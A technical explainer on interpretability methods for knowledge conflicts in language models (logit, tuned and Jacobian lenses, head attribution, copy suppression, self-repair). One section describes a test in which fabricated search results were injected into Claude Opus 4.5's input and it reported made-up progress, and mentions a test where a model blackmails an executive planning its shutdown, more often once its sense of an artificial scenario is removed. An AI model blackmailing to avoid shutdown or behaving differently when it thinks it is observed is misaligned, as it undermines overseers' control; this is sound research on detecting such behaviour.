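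Fouilhé and colleagues calculated the gap on capital questions in all their models, using the first token of each city and averaging over 500 prompts per condition. Each prompt contained either the false sentence or its negation ("The capital of Poland is not London"), with or without 128 tokens about plant cells before the question. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

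The negated sentence is a useful control because it keeps the word "London" but denies the claim. It lowered the in-context rate by 42 percentage points in Pythia-12B and had little effect in the smallest Pythia model.

The average gap can be near zero even when the model has a preference on each prompt. If half the prompts had a gap of +4 at some layer and the other half −4, the average would be zero. This could easily happen in Pythia-12B, which kept the memorised capital far more often for frequent countries than for rare ones. Plotting separate curves for prompts grouped by the model's final answer would show whether the two groups diverge at an earlier layer than the average suggests.

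### Readable is not the same as decided

The gap may open at a different layer from the one where the model settles on an answer, partly because the lens reads only the last position. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, Poland's attributes build up at the word "Poland" and reach the end of the prompt only in the upper layers. Warsaw could therefore be present elsewhere in the network long before it affects the gap.

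The information could also be at the last position in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't convert into a score. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the first equalled London's logit minus Warsaw's. At layer 10 the stream is (0, 3), so the gap between the logits is 0. A later MLP block adds the second number to the first, which makes the stream (3, 3) and the gap 3, so London is about 20 times as probable as Warsaw. If the later block always works this way, the stream at layer 10 already determined the outcome, even though the logit lens gave both cities the same logit at that layer.

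Later layers can also reverse the prediction that the lens gives at an earlier layer. If the stream at layer 10 were (2, 0), the lens would rank London first, but a later head that subtracted 5 from the first number would make Warsaw the answer.

Locating where the decision happens requires an intervention such as activation patching. An experimenter could replace the residual stream at layer 10 with the one from a run without the false sentence and check whether the answer changes. Direct logit attribution instead measures how much each head and MLP block adds to the final logits. Ortu and colleagues combined it with layer-by-layer curves of the two answers.

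### Correcting for different coordinates

The main objection to the logit lens is that a middle layer may not represent London in the same direction as the last layer does, as in the two-number example. The model only has to produce usable vectors at the end, and its later layers can convert the earlier vectors into that form. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises evidence from Belrose and colleagues that the residual stream's statistics differ more between layers that are further apart. They also found that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

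Their solution, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. It multiplies the layer's vector by a matrix A(ℓ) and adds a fixed vector b(ℓ) before unembedding:

logits(ℓ) = unembedding matrix × [A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)]

Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, while the model itself stays unchanged. This makes the lens better at predicting the output from early layers, but part of that prediction can come from the lens itself. For example, because text about Poland's capital usually leads to "Warsaw", a tuned lens could learn to convert any sign of "Poland" and "capital" in the stream into a high score for Warsaw, even at a layer where the model has not yet retrieved the city. On a prompt with a false sentence, the lens could then score the memorised answer highest at early layers even if the model never favoured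 it there.

The correction sometimes does not depend on the input. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. In the first third of the network, A barely changed the vector. When they removed b, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens, so its better predictions there came from b, which is the same for every prompt.

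In the formula above, that constant adds [u(London) − u(Warsaw)]·b(ℓ) to the gap at every layer. Subtracting the gap without the false sentence from the gap with it cancels this term, so this comparison is safer than reading a single curve.

The choice between the two lenses hardly matters for some purposes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in one analysis and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. This check was exploratory and used 100 prompts and a single random seed.

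### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, tries to measure what later layers do with a vector instead of learning to forecast the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector, for very small changes. The method has three steps:

1. For a passage of text, calculate how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the last layer's stream at t and at every later position.
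2. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix J(ℓ) per layer.
3. To read a vector, multiply it by J(ℓ), then apply the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax as usual.

In symbols,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

reading = softmax(unembedding matrix × norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

If J leaves its input unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the two-number example, J would include the later block's usual effect, which is to add the second number to the first, so it would turn (0, 3) into (3, 3) and show the preference for London at layer 10. But this works only if the block does the same thing in most text. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes, the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position, so averaging can hide a step that occurs only in questions about capitals.

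The average also includes later positions, so a high score for London means that the vector tends to make the model say "London" at some point, not necessarily as the next word. This makes the Jacobian lens a poor tool for estimating the layer gap, which concerns only the next token. The sizes of its scores also need careful interpretation. The lens deals with changes in log-probability, which equal changes in probability divided by the probability itself. Partly for this reason, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) predicts only the order of the concepts the lens finds.

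Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt that require an unspoken intermediate step. In one prompt, the answer is "red" and the intermediate step is identifying Mars as the subject of the question. They counted how often each lens ranked the intermediate word among its top tokens at any layer, and also measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token.

| Lens | What it does to the vector before unembedding | Finding intermediate words | Predicting the next token |
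|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Final normalisation only | Second | Second through most of the network |
| Tuned lens | Applies a learned matrix and adds a constant | Worst | Best at every layer |
| Jacobian lens | Multiplies it by the average Jacobian | Best on all six kinds of prompt | Worst through most of the network |

On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network and mostly skipped the intermediate step. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but produced meaningless fragments below 58 per cent, where the Jacobian lens still showed "color". The Jacobian lens had a modest advantage over the logit lens on prompts of this kind and a larger one on others, such as those with misspelt words or rhymes. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

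They also tested whether the model uses the directions each lens finds. On prompts like the Mars one, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the other lenses' directions. This is better evidence for the method than the word rankings, because a lens can rank a word highly even if later layers don't respond to the direction it found.

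In Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens began to show useful intermediate words only about 62 per cent of the way through the network. If the models in the capitals experiment are similar, the gap in Fouilhé and colleagues' curves may open late partly because the lens works poorly in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens doesn't fully solve this problem, since its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or hold it in a form that the lens can't read.

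### Fabricated search results

Internal readings can be most informative when a supplied fact does not appear in the answer. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI auditor told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results in its reply and reported made-up progress in the field.

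The reply alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the results, failed to connect them with its task, or read and rejected them. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at a position inside the fabricated text, before the reply began. The top words included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". They concluded that the model had recognised a prompt injection (text planted in a model's input to manipulate it) and left out the results for that reason. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the top words at the question mark changed to "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

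The readings make it unlikely that the model overlooked the text. They don't show why it left the allegations out, because Gurnee and colleagues report no intervention on this transcript. "Fake" is also ambiguous, because in another test they treat it as a sign that the model suspects the whole scenario is artificial. "Prompt" and "injection" fit the narrower interpretation better, but the lens lists words without showing how they relate to each other.

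In that other test, the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The same intervention in the search-results test would have shown whether the recognition affected the reply. If the model had then repeated the allegations, the evidence for the explanation would be much stronger.

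### A failed replication on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens had no such advantage in a small independent test on GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's actual next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also did worst on this measure in the original comparison, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

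On words one to five positions ahead, the Jacobian lens scored 8 to 9 nats below the logit lens in GPT-2 small and 5 to 7 nats below it in GPT-2 medium. This second result is harder to explain, because the Jacobian lens averages over later positions and so should do comparatively well at predicting words further ahead.

In the test, fitting the lens on 150 passages instead of the original 30 made almost no difference, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each passage mattered more. It improved the lens's typical rank for the next token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens. In Sonnet 4.5, skipping the first few tokens had brought no meaningful improvement.

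The GPT-2 test shows that the lens's advantage isn't universal. It doesn't weaken the main evidence for the method, because it didn't include a search for unspoken intermediate words or interventions on the directions found. A separate replication on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 reproduced several of the original experiments with a lens fitted on 25 passages. The lens may need a larger model, although Qwen and GPT-2 also differ in design and training. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models contain the kind of representation the lens is meant to find.

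The GPT-2 test also showed that part of every lens's reading is the same for all prompts. In GPT-2, this part had a correlation of 0.66 with token frequency, so a lens can get good ranks by giving high scores to commas and other common tokens. It may also score London above Warsaw at some layers just because "London" is the more common word, which is another reason to subtract the reading taken without the false sentence.

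### Vectors that work although the lens cannot read them

A blank reading doesn't prove that information is absent. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, a Jacobian lens aimed at the final state showed only punctuation during the first three loops. The effect of a small change faded at the boundary between loops, and aiming the lens at a nearer target made the readings informative.

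Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this more broadly with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when an experimenter adds them to the residual stream. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf recorded the stream at the last position in 15 prompts with worked examples and 15 without, and subtracted the second average from the first:

function vector = average h(ℓ) with examples − average h(ℓ) without examples

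The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of the 72 combinations, Nadaf measured how often the model answered correctly with the vector added, and how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer in its top ten without the vector. A rate above 10 per cent counted as success. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations. In ten, adding the vector worked but the lens failed at every layer. Only the lens succeeded in three, and neither method did in one.

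The most striking result for factual recall came from naming capitals with the base Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 per cent of the time, while the lens reached at most 5.6 per cent, at layer 32.

That contrast is probably weaker evidence about the lens than it appears. Layer 32 is the model's last layer, where the lens reading is the model's own next-token prediction, so the lens can't fail to show an answer the model was about to give. The 5.6 per cent result there means that, without the vector, the model rarely had the expected token among its top ten.

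The figure is also surprisingly low, given that Niu and colleagues found that the same model ranked the right capital first on their questions. The difference may come from the prompts, some of which looked like computer code, or from the choice of token, such as "Paris" with or without a leading space. The test of the vector was more lenient because the capital could appear anywhere in the first five tokens the model wrote.

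The follow-up checks don't remove this doubt. In a separate count of 14 similar cases, a simplified tuned lens made the answer readable in only one. But this lens is trained to reproduce the last layer's output, so it can't recover an answer missing from that output.

Nadaf also trained a small neural network to find the answers in the stream, and it succeeded in five of the ten original cases. For capitals in base Llama, the network ranked the right answer in its top ten 39.6 per cent of the time, 27 percentage points more often than an identical network trained on shuffled labels. This suggests the stream held some information about the capital that the unembedding matrix didn't pick out, although the test set had only about 18 countries.

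The comparison with shuffled labels was essential. On the colours of objects, the trained network had the right answer in its top ten more than 80 per cent of the time for every model, but the network with shuffled labels did at least as well. There are so few common colours that listing them was enough to reach this score.

Nadaf's better evidence comes from reading the function vectors. Even vectors that made the model answer correctly more than 90 per cent of the time produced mostly meaningless word fragments when unembedded, and on average no more than 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens were correct answers. The vectors also worked best in fairly early layers, while answers usually became readable only in late ones. This fits Nadaf's interpretation that a function vector specifies the operation and later layers compute the answer. A false sentence about Poland could act in a similar way,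 for example by changing which earlier words the later heads attend to. It would then affect the choice of city before any lens showed London.

### How far the methods agree

Patchscopes, another way to read a vector, uses the model itself as the decoder. The experimenter inserts the vector into a second prompt, such as a list in which each item is written twice, and lets the model continue. The model can perform a more complex translation than a single matrix can. However, Barez and colleagues warn that the inserted vector may be unlike any that normally occurs at that point in the model, which can distort the result.

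*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes and the tuned lens on models solving problems in written steps. At the end of each step, the researchers used each method to check whether the model's internal state already indicated the correct final answer. With the logit lens, they counted the answer as present if its probability was above 0.3. Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on 75.6 per cent of steps at middle layers and 74.7 per cent at the final layer. The tuned lens agreed with it on at least 99.2 per cent of steps in each of four combinations of model and test.

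When the logit lens and Patchscopes disagreed, Patchscopes had nearly always found an answer that the logit lens missed. This happened in about a quarter of all steps. The logit lens alone found the answer in none of the steps at middle layers and in 1.5 per cent at the final layer. Patchscopes therefore agreed with the logit lens much more often when the logit lens found the answer than when it didn't.

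The near-perfect agreement with the tuned lens is less informative. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is usually no, two methods can agree in almost every case and still rank the words below the threshold quite differently. The measurements also come from multi-step reasoning, so they don't show how often the methods would agree about London and Warsaw in a knowledge conflict.

### What a reading supports

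Suppose the logit lens gives a gap of +2 at layer 20 with the false sentence and −3 without it. The false sentence has then shifted the gap at the last position by 5 towards London. This is good evidence that information from the sentence has reached that position by layer 20, though it may have arrived earlier in a form the lens can't detect.

The shift could still come from the word "London" alone, so a lens reading needs the same controls as the output logits.

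Testing whether later layers rely on the shift requires changing the stream. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category and name it. When the model was about to output "Soccer", they swapped the Jacobian lens's direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the output became "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

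A similar swap at layer 20, replacing London with Warsaw, would test whether the later layers respond to what the lens shows. If the model still answered London, those layers might be getting London from another direction in the stream, or from the false sentence itself, which later attention heads can still attend to.

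## Attention heads that raise the in-context answer or hold it down

The logit lens shows how far London leads Warsaw after each layer, but not which components produced the lead. Researchers use direct logit attribution to divide the final logit difference among the attention heads and MLP blocks. They have found heads that raise the in-context answer's logit and heads that lower it, although the amount attributed to a head can mislead readers about what the head does.

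### Splitting the logit difference

An attention layer joins the results of its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. Cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding up the products gives the same total. Each head therefore has its own output vector in the residual stream, which researchers can compare with the unembedding vectors of the two answers:

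contribution of head h = [u(London) − u(Warsaw)]·(output of head h) / σ

Here σ is the number the model divides the final vector by before unembedding it. In RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, σ is the square root of the average of the vector's squared entries.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for London and (0, 1) for Warsaw. Three components write to the stream, and the final vector is (14, 2), so σ is 10.

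| Component | Output | Adds to London's logit | Adds to Warsaw's logit | Adds to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (7, 1) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Head B | (−3, 1) | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| MLP block | (10, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | (14, 2) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Head A raises London's logit relative to Warsaw's. Head B does the opposite, mostly by lowering London's logit, which the last column alone doesn't show.

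*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows, in deriving the method, that the contributions add up to the model's actual logit difference only if σ keeps its value from the original run. Removing a component changes σ. Without head A, the final vector would be (7, 1) and σ would be 5, so London's lead would remain 1.2, even though attribution assigns half of that lead to head A. Normalisation also offsets part of the effect of removing a head in real models, though rarely all of it.

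### A memory head in Pythia-1.4B

Yu and colleagues applied head attribution to the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using 100 prompts about capitals on which the model gave the in-context answer and 100 on which it gave the memorised one. Several heads consistently favoured one answer or the other. Yu and colleagues then multiplied the value vectors of each candidate head by a factor α. A factor of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes its output, and a negative factor reverses it. They kept the two heads with the strongest effects, a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19.

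Setting α to −0.7 for the memory head raised the share of in-context answers on the full set of prompts from 26 to 86 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 88). Memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent, and the country's frequency no longer made a difference. This shows that one head can control the answer, but not that it normally does. At −0.7 the head pushes against Warsaw with 70 per cent of its usual strength, so the direct change is 1.7 times the change from removing the head.

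Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers to only about 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough when MLP blocks store the facts. Strengthening the in-context head raised the share of in-context answers by 12 percentage points and lowered the share of memorised answers by about 20, so the model gave neither city more often.

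The memory head may have more to do with geography than with memory in general. Yu and colleagues decomposed its weights to find the main directions in which it can write, and unembedding these directions gave many geographical words. When they scaled the same head by the same factor on CounterFact, which also covers companies, names and dates, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer in-context answers and more answers that were neither. They didn't search for new heads on CounterFact, so other heads could have a similar effect there.

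### Two heads in GPT-2 that lower the false answer

Ortu and colleagues used a wider range of facts. GPT-2 small ranked the in-context answer above the factual one on 96 per cent of their 10,000 "Redefine" prompts, such as the one that attributes the iPhone to Google.

The first analysis applied the logit lens at every position in the prompt. In early layers, the memorised answer's logit was highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the in-context answer's logit was highest where that answer appeared ("Google"). In later layers, both were highest at the last position. At that position, the in-context answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and by the final layer both logits had risen from below 1 to around 15. Attention blocks contributed more to the in-context answer's lead than MLP blocks did.

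The reading at the subject is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it looks, because many subjects contain the factual answer, as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" do. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the answer in the subject of 62 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) looked separately at prompts about arts and entertainment, whose subjects tend not to include the answer, and found that neither the factual answer nor the in-context one had a high logit at the subject.

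Dotsinski and colleagues also found a problem with how the prompts were selected. Ortu and colleagues say they kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000. For the rest, the "memorised answer" is the true answer but not the one the model ranked first. The main findings about individual heads held when Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the analysis on prompts that met the selection criterion.

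Those findings concern a small number of heads in the later layers. For example, heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 supplied 65 per cent of that layer's push towards the in-context answer. Two others, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), supplied about 70 per cent of the attention heads' total push against it.

L10H7 and L11H10 attend mainly to the false answer and lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, more than any other heads in the network. They add less to the memorised answer's logit than the average head in their layers, although they might be expected to read that answer from the subject and add it to the prediction. In the iPhone example, they make Apple more likely by lowering Google's logit.

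To test this, Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, which reduced memorised answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Separately, they multiplied each head's attention from the last position to the false answer by five. This changed only two of the network's 33,264 attention values but raised memorised answers to 50 per cent. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the rate from 30 to 50 per cent.

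### Rejecting false claims or suppressing copies

In all these prompts, the word whose logit the heads lower is both false and copied from the prompt. The heads might lower it because it conflicts with what the model has learned, or they might equally lower any word the model is about to repeat, true or not.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and concluded that it mostly does the second. They describe copy suppression in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

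1. Earlier components predict that the next word is one already in the text, in this case "love".
2. The copy suppression head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the right continuation, "war", more probable.

By layer 10, the residual stream at the last position already points partly in the direction that gives "love" a high logit. Head L10H7 builds its query from that stream, and the query matches the key at the position where "love" occurred. The head therefore responds to a word that is in the prompt and is already predicted to come next, whether or not it is a true answer.

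McDougall and colleagues checked this against the head's weights as well as its behaviour. Given a query made from one token's unembedding vector, the head attended most strongly to that same token for 96 per cent of the vocabulary. When it attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most in 85 per cent of cases. They then built a reduced version of the head that could only suppress words the model was already predicting, and measured how much of its effect remained:

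effect explained = 1 − KL(normal model || model with reduced head) / KL(normal model || model without the head)

"Without the head" means that the head's direct contribution to the output is replaced by its average. The reduced version preserved 76.9 per cent of the effect on web text. This is unusually thorough evidence for one head, but it comes from GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

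They also suggest reasons why training produces such heads. One is that a model first learns to copy too readily and then learns to correct for it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides some support for this. In a model with 160 million parameters, a group of copying heads first clearly harmed performance on a task with repeated names at training step 1,800, and a group of suppressing heads first became reliably helpful at step 6,000. However, the experimenters chose the suppressing heads by their effect in the fully trained model and could have missed heads that suppressed copying only earlier in training.

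#### A test with true statements

Campregher and colleagues compared the two explanations by replacing the false statements in Ortu and colleagues' prompts with true ones. The prompt now states that Apple developed the iPhone, and the model has to complete the same sentence. Strengthening the heads should make little difference if they suppress false claims, but should make the model give the right answer less often if they suppress copying.

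Correct answers became steadily less common as Campregher and colleagues strengthened the heads. In GPT-2, the rate was below 90 per cent when they multiplied the heads' attention by five and below 70 per cent at a factor of ten. In Pythia-6.9B it was also below 70 per cent at a factor of ten, and most of the other responses were "the" or "also". These results favour general copy suppression. However, a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, and large enough changes to any head can disrupt a model. But with the false statements, strengthening random heads in the same layers by up to ten times mostly left GPT-2's answers unchanged, so the choice of heads matters.

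Campregher and colleagues also separated the prompts whose subject contains the memorised answer from the rest. When they multiplied the two heads' attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the memorised answer in 71 per cent of the first group but only 23 per cent of the second. In another 45 per cent of the second group it gave neither answer. Lowering Google's logit doesn't raise Apple's, so something else has to make Apple the next most likely word. Often that seems to be the maker's name appearing in the product's name, which the intervention doesn't affect because it changes only the attention to the false answer. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. In prompts without them, the same kind of change raised its share of memorised answers from about 30 to 40 per cent.

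A rise in "factual" answers after strengthening these heads is therefore poor evidence that the model has become better at recalling facts or spotting false claims. If the prompt contains a correct update, such as the winner of the latest World Cup, strengthening the heads should also make the model less likely to use it.

### Other prompts and other models

The size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Campregher and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the memorised answer in 412 of 10,000 cases when the prompt repeated its false sentence word for word, and in 2,186 when the false claim had a different form ("Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."). Multiplying the heads' attention by five raised these numbers to 5,032 and 7,651. At a factor of 100, however, the model gave the memorised answer in only 70 cases with the repeated sentence and nine with the other form.

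Dotsinski and colleagues tried other words in place of "Redefine", and replaced the unfinished sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer, as a share of all cases in which it gave either the memorised or the in-context answer.

| Prompt | Unchanged model | Attention of L10H7 and L11H10 multiplied by five |
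|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Assess" | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question had about as much effect as strengthening the heads. A question doesn't repeat the opening of the false sentence, so induction heads have less repeated text to match. The 94 per cent in the last row overstates how often the model gave the memorised answer, because it leaves out the responses that gave neither the memorised nor the in-context answer, about a third of the total. The model gave the memorised answer for 64 per cent of all 4,329 prompts.

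The results also varied by topic. Prompts about vehicles or computers made up over half of the original GPT-2 set and most often contained the answer in the subject. Strengthening the two heads made the memorised answer more common than the in-context one for these two topics and for internet and telecommunications. For every other topic, the in-context answer remained more common.

An average over a mixed set of facts can hide an influential head. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the in-context answer when the answer was a place and the memorised one when it was a language. Its average contribution over the whole set was almost zero.

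In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the in-context answer, but none that favoured the memorised answer to a similar degree. Switching off that head, or multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the memorised answer, raised the share of memorised answers from 15 per cent to at most 22 per cent. They suggest that the effect may be spread over more heads in Llama, or that attribution may fail to find the heads that matter. About half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer, which they could not explain.

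### Effects that pass through later components

Attribution measures only direct effects, so it might assign a score of zero to an early head that moves the word "Poland" to a position where a later MLP block uses it to retrieve Warsaw.

Removing a head and running the rest of the model again measures the head's total effect, which includes these indirect contributions. The total effect can be smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a useful head should also damage whatever depends on it. McGrath and colleagues found this for layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts without false statements. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and for most prompts and layers, the answer's logit fell by less than the direct effect estimated by attribution.

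This happened because later layers changed their output. In some cases, another attention layer began to write more of the answer, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit. This kind of compensation is known as self-repair.

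Two arrangements can make a head look important by attribution but unimportant by removal. Suppose a head adds 2 to Warsaw's logit. If a later block always subtracts whatever the head wrote, their total contribution is 0 with or without the head. If a backup head adds 2 only when the first head is missing, the total is 2 in both cases. Attribution credits the first head with 2 in either arrangement. To tell the arrangements apart, a researcher has to compare what the later components write before and after the removal.

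Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Adding a fixed percentage to results therefore can't correct for it.

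Some of this compensation comes from normalisation rather than from other heads or MLP blocks. As in the example with head A, removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, and normalisation then magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero can change the vector's length especially strongly, so they recommend using other replacement values or keeping the normalisation factor fixed. Researchers set outputs to zero in the entrainment experiments, which is another reason for caution about the results.

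Copy suppression also produces self-repair. L10H7 lowers London's logit because earlier heads have raised it. If an experimenter removes one of those earlier heads, L10H7 has less to suppress, so London's logit falls by less than the removed head contributed. McDougall and colleagues measured this on unfinished sentences about two named people. In one, John and Mary are at a store, Mary hands some milk to someone, and GPT-2 small should complete the sentence with "John". After they removed the three main heads that copy the name, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which began copying the name.

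L11H10 lowers a word's logit less when L10H7 has already lowered it, so it can also compensate when L10H7 is missing. Ortu and colleagues removed both heads at once, which avoids this compensation and probably measures their importance better than removing either alone.

### Contributions that later heads erase

Attribution also assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear exception in a small model with four layers. They tracked how much of one early head's output, b, remained in the stream, a, with the ratio

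share remaining = a·b / (b·b)

The share was about 1 after the early head wrote its output and stayed there until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote vectors in the opposite direction and together removed about 90 per cent of that output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the early head's output from the values these six heads read, the share after that layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The six heads were therefore responding to the early head's output, not writing the opposite by coincidence.

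Attribution still counts the early head's full contribution, because it unembeds the head's output without accounting for what later heads do to it. For example, the model continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and attribution suggests that the early head favours "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, the head's apparent preference for "bottom" hardly changed. The same replacement strongly affected four other heads that attribution had ranked as important, as expected if those heads were using the prompt.

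Much larger models show a pattern related to the one found in a single head of the four-layer model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which shows that the reversal depends on the earlier layer's output. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

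It is unclear how much this affects the results on knowledge conflicts. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model behind most of the evidence about L10H7 and L11H10. In the models that have it, the reversal is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while the heads that Dotsinski and colleagues singled out in Llama are in the last few layers. The similarity is also computed over the whole vector, so it doesn't show whether a layer reverses the small part that separates London from Warsaw. Attributions to heads in the early and middle layers of a recent model are more likely to be affected.

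Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a head on prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with activation patching. For the Poland prompt, an experimenter could replace the head's output with its output after "The capital of Chile is London" and then run the later layers. If London's lead over Warsaw shrank, the head's original output would carry some information about the claim itself. An unchanged lead would be harder to interpret, because the head might respond only to the word "London", or later components might have compensated for the change.

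## Whether fixed parts of the model choose between memory and context

The single-head results from Yu and colleagues and from Ortu and colleagues suggest that some attention heads promote the answer from memory and others the answer from context, and that the model's answer depends on which group is stronger. If so, a researcher could find the two groups once and then control the model's answers by removing one group. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried this on eight models in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, and it worked very well on questions about capitals.

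### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues first traced how information reaches the last position in GPT-2 XL by blocking that position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. Information about the relation in the question arrived first, followed by information about the country. In the middle and late layers, the last position also drew on the false sentence. When the model gave the memorised answer, blocking attention to the false capital made that answer more probable, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. So a false sentence about Poland also helps the model recall Warsaw, because it mentions Poland.

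To find the heads involved, they used path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces a single head's output with its output on a second prompt. All other heads keep their original values, so the measured effect can't pass through them.

The second prompt was the same except that a placeholder for an unknown word replaced the false capital. A head's score was the resulting change in the in-context answer's lead:

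score = [P(in-context) − P(memorised)] in the original run − [P(in-context) − P(memorised)] with the head patched

Context heads score high because they pass on the false capital. Jin and colleagues found memory heads with a similar procedure, then set the outputs of one group of heads to zero. They used a separate set of prompts to choose how many heads to remove.

| Model | Memorised rate, before → after removing context heads | In-context rate, before → after removing memory heads |
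|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
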